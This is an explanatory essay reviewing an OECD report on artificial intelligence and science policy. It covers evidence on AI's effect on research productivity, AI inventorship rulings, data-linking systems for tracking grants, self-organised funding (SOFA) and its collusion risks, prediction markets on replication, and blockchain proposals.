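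### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

The best evidence on ordinary research comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

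But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also spent substantial time checking the AI's output.

Researchers can save a lot of time with AI and still fall behind. Suppose a project takes ten months, four at a desk and six in a laboratory. If AI doubles the speed of the desk work, the project takes eight months. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still take six. Meanwhile, the team thinks of new experiments faster, but the laboratory can run no more than before. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by tasks AI may not yet be very good at.

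Closed-loop laboratories were supposed to remove this limit, and some exist. The 2023 book describes a robot chemist at the University of Liverpool that moves around the laboratory by itself, chooses among almost 100 million possible experiments and stops only to recharge. Such machines can greatly speed up the work they are built for. But King and Hector Zenil report in the same book that participants at a 2020 workshop expected systems this autonomous to take 10 to 15 years to become widespread.

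Two studies from other AI companies also suggest that scientists use AI unevenly. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) examined more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. In Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), economists studied 207,000 research sessions with the company's model, Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the economists found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they considered hardest.

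All three studies come from companies that sell AI, and the scientists estimated their own time savings. The finding about backlogs is more persuasive because Google had little to gain from it. Independent evidence has also had problems. A widely discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that AI had greatly increased the discovery of new materials at a large company. MIT later announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

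AI is clearly saving scientists time, but nobody has yet shown that it has reversed the decline Bloom measured. A reversal would require results to grow faster relative to total research effort, and hours saved at a desk are only a small factor in that.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

AI could make individual scientists more successful while making science as a whole less varied. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) found both effects. A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which gives scientists an incentive to move to those topics and leaves fewer people working on questions with little data.

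The scientists in Codreanu's survey also reported a shift towards safer questions, but they reported more insights from other fields, which should broaden research. AI may also influence the choice of topic directly. In 2023, Zenil and King wrote that computers could not yet formulate interesting research questions. By 2026, Liao and his colleagues had found that scientists exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. If many of them get similar suggestions, their research could converge.

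AI can't fully explain any narrowing. In the OECD's 2023 book, Staša Milojević measured the range of ideas in the scientific literature by counting distinct phrases in paper titles. That range stopped growing in the mid-2000s, well before most scientists used AI. AI is more likely adding to existing pressures, such as the need to publish often.

### Can a machine be an inventor?

Nolan asked whether intellectual property law would need to change if machines can invent. He noted that the law did not specify whether an AI system could hold rights of its own. He also foresaw disputes over ownership. If one company licenses an AI system from another and improves it with its own data, both have a claim to the improved version.

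Courts have since settled part of the question. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that an inventor must be human. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023.

Neither ruling prevents people from patenting inventions made with AI's help, as long as they contribute enough to count as inventors. But if the machine does all of the inventing, nobody qualifies. Some people would change the law to preserve the incentive to invest in such machines. Others reply that a machine needs no incentive, and that its owner can profit from the invention in other ways.

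King had already run into a similar problem when he wanted to list Adam as a co-author of a scientific paper, because the lead author had to sign a declaration that all the authors had agreed to submit it.

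## How did the report want governments to change their own policies and methods?

Better tools raise productivity only if people use them, so the report advises governments on how to help firms adopt digital technology. It also suggests ways for governments to use that technology in their own decisions about research.

### Helping firms to adopt technology

Atkinson and Ezell's survey showed that few manufacturers were ready for AI when Nolan wrote. Smaller companies were behind even on older technology. In Europe, 36% of surveyed companies with 50 to 249 employees used industrial robots, compared with 74% of those with 1,000 or more.

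Nolan thought data were a large part of the problem. Data scientists often spent 80% of their time cleaning and labelling a company's data before they could use AI. A company may also have too few examples. For example, 359 offshore oil rigs were operating in the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico in January 2018, and costly accidents are rare, so a single operator has few to study. A model trained on every operator's records would predict accidents better, but operators may regard their records as commercial secrets. Nolan wanted governments to act as brokers, for instance by drafting model contracts that set out who may use shared data and for what.

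The report also called for officials to know more about particular industries. American specialists saw an opportunity to use 3D-printed metal parts in commercial aviation, but the technology was not yet reliable enough for aircraft. Governments could help by funding databases on how printed metals behave and by arranging for laboratories and manufacturers to share results, but someone in government would first have to understand both printing and aircraft well enough to recognise the opportunity.

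Small firms mainly lacked expertise. About 15% of small and medium-sized European firms employed a computing specialist, compared with 75% of large ones. Nolan recommended practical help, such as Germany's collection of more than 300 examples of digital technology in industry, Singapore's list of pre-approved products, and places where firms can test equipment before buying it. These measures are more useful to a firm that doesn't know which robot to buy than to a firm that can't afford a failed project.

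About 20% of firms used AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2023, according to OECD statistics. But about half of large firms used it, compared with roughly one in six small ones, so the gap that worried Nolan remains.

### Tracing what a grant produced

A ministry may fund thousands of projects and have no easy way to find out what they produced, because funders keep the grant records, universities keep the staff records, and private companies run the main databases of papers. In Chapter 7, Keenan and colleagues describe digital science and innovation policy (DSIP) systems, which link these records and sometimes add patents or information from company websites.

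It is hard to link grants to papers using names alone. Suppose a ministry wants to know which papers came out of a cancer grant to Maria Silva. One journal lists her as "M. A. Silva", and several other researchers share her name. Persistent identifiers avoid this problem by giving each person or document a permanent code. Silva has an ORCID, a 16-digit number for researchers, and each of her papers has a DOI, a code for documents. If the grant record contains her ORCID, and a paper's record contains both her ORCID and the grant number, a computer can connect Silva, the grant and the paper, even if she has changed her name or moved to another university.

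The ministry then knows that Silva credited the grant, but not whether she would have written the paper without it. If she credited three grants, someone still has to decide how much of the paper to attribute to each.

The chapter's evidence comes from a survey in 2017 and 2018. Delegates to the OECD's science committee identified 61 DSIP systems in their countries, managers of 39 of them completed a questionnaire, and OECD staff held 20 follow-up interviews. The 39 systems came from 29 countries, according to an earlier version of the chapter by Plekhanov, Keenan and colleagues. Because officials chose the systems, the survey probably reflects the most visible projects better than typical ones.

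Estonia's system, ETIS, is among the most complete. Researchers use it to apply for grants and report on them, universities use it to manage their research records, funders use it to assess applications, and the government uses it for national evaluations. A researcher can enter a publication once and use the record for all these purposes.

### Bad links, bad metrics and dependence on vendors

Keenan and colleagues warn of three dangers, the simplest being that the data can't be linked. Managers named data quality and incompatible systems as two of their biggest problems. Plekhanov and colleagues found that the people building these systems often underestimated the work, which led to delays and overspending. Even in Norway, where people readily share data with the government, several ministries and agencies ran separate experiments with little co-ordination.

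Another danger is that officials will judge scientists by whatever is easy to count. More than half of the systems surveyed were already used in research assessment. The chapter's main example of misuse is the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive. Librarians first used it to choose subscriptions, but universities later used it to judge individual researchers. Suppose a journal publishes ten papers, of which one receives 91 citations and the others receive one each. All ten authors can say they published in a journal with an impact factor of ten, although nine of their papers were cited only once.

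The third danger is dependence on a few companies. Elsevier is the world's largest academic publisher and owns Scopus, a major database of papers and citations. It sells many of the components of a DSIP system, as do Clarivate and the Holtzbrinck group. Buying from them is quick and saves governments from hiring their own experts. But a government could end up paying for access to data about research it funded, and relying on measures whose workings the company keeps secret. Keenan and colleagues advised governments to keep public data open and to avoid systems that would be hard to leave.

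The chapter suggested that free services such as Microsoft Academic could become key parts of national systems, but Microsoft closed the service at the end of 2021. By then, the non-profit OurResearch had begun to build a replacement, OpenAlex. It could do this because Microsoft had released the underlying data under an open licence.

Universities and funders have since committed to open data of this kind. Signatories of the Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information, launched in 2024, promise to make openness the default for the information they use to evaluate research. Openness helps reduce dependence on vendors and lets scientists check the data behind decisions about them, but it does not stop evaluators from misusing the numbers.

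Reformers of research assessment have tried to deal with that separately. Keenan and colleagues endorsed two existing statements, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment and the Leiden Manifesto, both of which warn against judging people by simple metrics. In 2022, European universities and funders drew up a broader agreement, whose signatories commit to rely mainly on expert judgement and to stop using impact factors inappropriately. In 2024, the coalition behind it, CoARA, began offering institutions money to carry out the agreement, with up to €30,000 for a pilot project. CoARA's *CF1 Selected Projects* lists 25 projects in the first round. The funding is enough to try out new forms and procedures, but it is small compared with the career incentives that the reformers want to change.

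Dropping metrics also has drawbacks. In Times Higher Education's *Open science ‘has turned Dutch research funding into lottery’*, the cell biologist Matilde Galli complains that the Dutch research funder was rejecting some exceptional young scientists before they could submit a full proposal. In her view, assessors from outside a field struggle to judge a proposal's strength, so they rely on general criteria such as contributions to open science. If she is right, the reform has partly replaced metrics with another easy proxy for quality.

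### What if scientists funded one another?

A box in Chapter 1 contains a much more radical proposal. Most funders choose projects by peer review, in which panels of scientists assess written applications, which takes a lot of time. Nolan cites an Australian study which found that researchers spent 400 years of working time on unsuccessful proposals to one health research fund. *Selecteren voor kwaliteit* (2018), by the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, the CPB, estimated that it cost €9.5 million to distribute €40 million in grants to researchers with new PhDs. Writing the applications appeared to be the largest part of that cost, and fewer than one in five applications to the national research council, the NWO, succeeded.

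Johan Bollen, a computer scientist at Indiana University, proposed abolishing grant applications. Under self-organised funding allocation (SOFA), every qualified scientist gets the same basic grant each year. Each must then pass on a fixed share of everything they receive, including donations from colleagues, to other scientists of their choice.

Suppose three scientists, A, B and C, each get a basic grant of $100,000 and must donate half of whatever they receive. Donations arrive the following year. A and C both admire B and give B their full donations. B splits B's donation equally between A and C.

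| Year | A and C each receive | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $125,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| 4 | $156,250 | $250,000 |
| Eventually | about $166,700 | about $266,700 |

The amounts stop changing once each person's income equals the basic grant plus the others' donations to them. B gets $100,000 from the funder and about $83,300 from each of the other two. After making their own donations, B keeps about $133,300 and the others keep about $83,300 each. Together they keep $300,000, the same amount the funder pays in. A scientist who received no donations would still keep $50,000.

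Bollen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation (*Collective allocation of science funding*, 2013). They used citations from 1992 to 2010 as a stand-in for scientists' choices. From 2000 onwards, each simulated scientist received $100,000 a year and donated to others in proportion to how often he or she had cited them in the previous five years. The researchers compared the results with 347,364 grant amounts from the two main American funders of research. A few scientists ended up with much more than the rest, and Nolan reports that the simulation, which involved no proposals, produced an overall distribution similar to that of grant review.

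This is a good argument about cost but weaker evidence about quality, since two systems can be equally unequal in how they distribute money and still favour different people. Scientists might also donate differently from how they cite. A biologist may cite a standard method in every paper without thinking that its inventor needs more money.

One objection is that SOFA would reward popularity, since a famous scientist who is good at publicity might attract donations that a better but quieter colleague would not. Defenders can reply that reputation already influences review panels, and that SOFA at least guarantees everyone some money. It also gives scientists a reason to share their work, since colleagues can't support research they don't know about. But the guaranteed sum wouldn't pay for a large instrument, so governments would still need ordinary grants for expensive research. Nolan expected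 SOFA to complement peer review.

Collusion is the more serious problem. If A and C agree to give all their donations to each other while B still divides money between them, A and C each keep $125,000 and B keeps only $50,000. A and C both gain by ignoring the scientist they think is best. Nolan describes two safeguards. Donations would be anonymous, and scientists could not give to themselves, their students or colleagues at the same institution. Anonymity makes it harder for A to check that C has kept the bargain. The funder could also look for pairs of scientists who repeatedly exchange money, but two honest researchers who admire each other's work would produce the same pattern.

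### The Dutch pilot that never came

Only a trial could show how much collusion there would be, and the Netherlands came closest to holding one. Nolan writes that the Dutch parliament mandated the NWO in 2018 to explore a pilot, but the political push began two years earlier. According to *Research funding may be allocated differently* (Kleis, 2016), the government accepted a motion in June 2016 from Eppo Bruins, a member of parliament who wanted to try new ways of funding research and pointed to SOFA. The record of the debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, shows that Bruins said the NWO should get on with it instead of studying how to do it.

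In 2018, the CPB suggested an experiment in which researchers would give away about half of their budgets. Erasmus Magazine's *CPB: millions of euros wasted on applications for popular research grants* reported that the NWO had "more or less shot down" the idea. The NWO's chairman, Stan Gielen, promised only that a few PhD students would look into it.

The Dutch debate moved towards a simpler remedy. The KNAW, the national academy of sciences, advised giving scientists with permanent posts a renewable personal grant, ranging from €250,000 for an assistant professor to €500,000 for a full professor. Like SOFA, this would guarantee scientists money, but it would avoid collusion because they would not fund each other. University managers would instead decide who received a grant and when.

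Funders elsewhere have also preferred milder changes. *Using democracy to award research funding* (2017) compared five alternatives to peer review, including donations between scientists, and noted that nobody had tested any of them in a large trial with real money. The Research on Research Institute now works with funders on experiments such as partial lotteries and "distributed" review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. One German funding programme held a lottery before peer review so that reviewers had fewer proposals to read. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* also found that the estimated cost fell.

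AI may force funders to go further. Wim van Saarloos, a former president of the KNAW, points out that language models make it quick and easy to write a plausible application. In *AI zal heroverweging van wetenschapsfinanciering afdwingen* (van Saarloos, 2026), he predicts that funders will have to concentrate on large grants, which applicants defend in person, and leave smaller sums to universities. He cites a European programme with about two grants to award, where preparing and reviewing the 215 applications cost more than the grants were worth. SOFA would avoid this problem, so the lack of a trial is more regrettable now than in 2018.

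### Betting on which findings will hold up

Nolan also suggested that governments use prediction markets, where people trade bets on a future event. A typical contract pays $1 if a published finding replicates, meaning that other researchers repeat the study and get the same result. If the contract costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the finding has a 60% chance of replicating should buy it. Such purchases push the price up, so the final price is a rough measure of how likely the traders collectively think replication is.

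Anna Dreber and colleagues tried this in 2015 with 44 psychology studies that other teams were already repeating. Researchers each received $100 to trade with, and each market stayed open for two weeks. By the time the paper appeared, 41 of the replications were finished and 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people before trading began.

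That is less impressive than it looks, because someone who had predicted failure every time would have been right in 61% of cases. The traders were also too optimistic. Their average price was about 55 cents, but only 39% of the findings replicated.

Later tests gave mixed results. In a 2016 project on 18 economics experiments, traders again expected too many findings to replicate. In a 2018 project on 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, they predicted 18 of the outcomes correctly. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four such projects, covering 103 findings, roughly half of which had replicated. The markets had predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly, but the average answers to a simple survey tracked the results almost as well as the market prices did.

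Scientists therefore know something about which findings are weak, and a funder could use that knowledge to decide which studies to repeat, possibly without a market to collect it. Markets also have to pay out eventually, so someone must repeat at least some of the studies, perhaps chosen at random. That is manageable for psychology experiments, but a bet on whether a research programme will lead to a useful drug would be much harder to settle, since traders might wait 20 years for their money. Nolan thought tradition was the main obstacle to using prediction markets in science policy, but these practical limits matter too.

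### Blockchain and policy experiments

The blockchain proposals have fared worst. Nolan described plans to pay peer reviewers in cryptocurrency, record data and negative results on a shared ledger, let algorithms train on data without copying it, and rent out idle computers as a global supercomputer. Some of these projects survived for years, and enthusiasts still promote "decentralised science", but none has become a normal part of publishing, peer review or data sharing. Nolan had already identified much of the reason. A blockchain can preserve a record without showing that it was true, and mistakes are awkward to correct if nobody can alter the record. He also expected most scientific blockchains to restrict who could take part. A trusted body that controls membership could usually run an ordinary database instead, which is simpler.

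The OECD's *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*, the latest edition of its regular review, favours policy experiments in general and calls for the benefits of innovation to reach beyond a few leading firms and regions. The CPB specifically advised the NWO to include a control group in any trial of a new way to award grants. A funder could, for example, run the same programme with and without a deadline and compare the applications.
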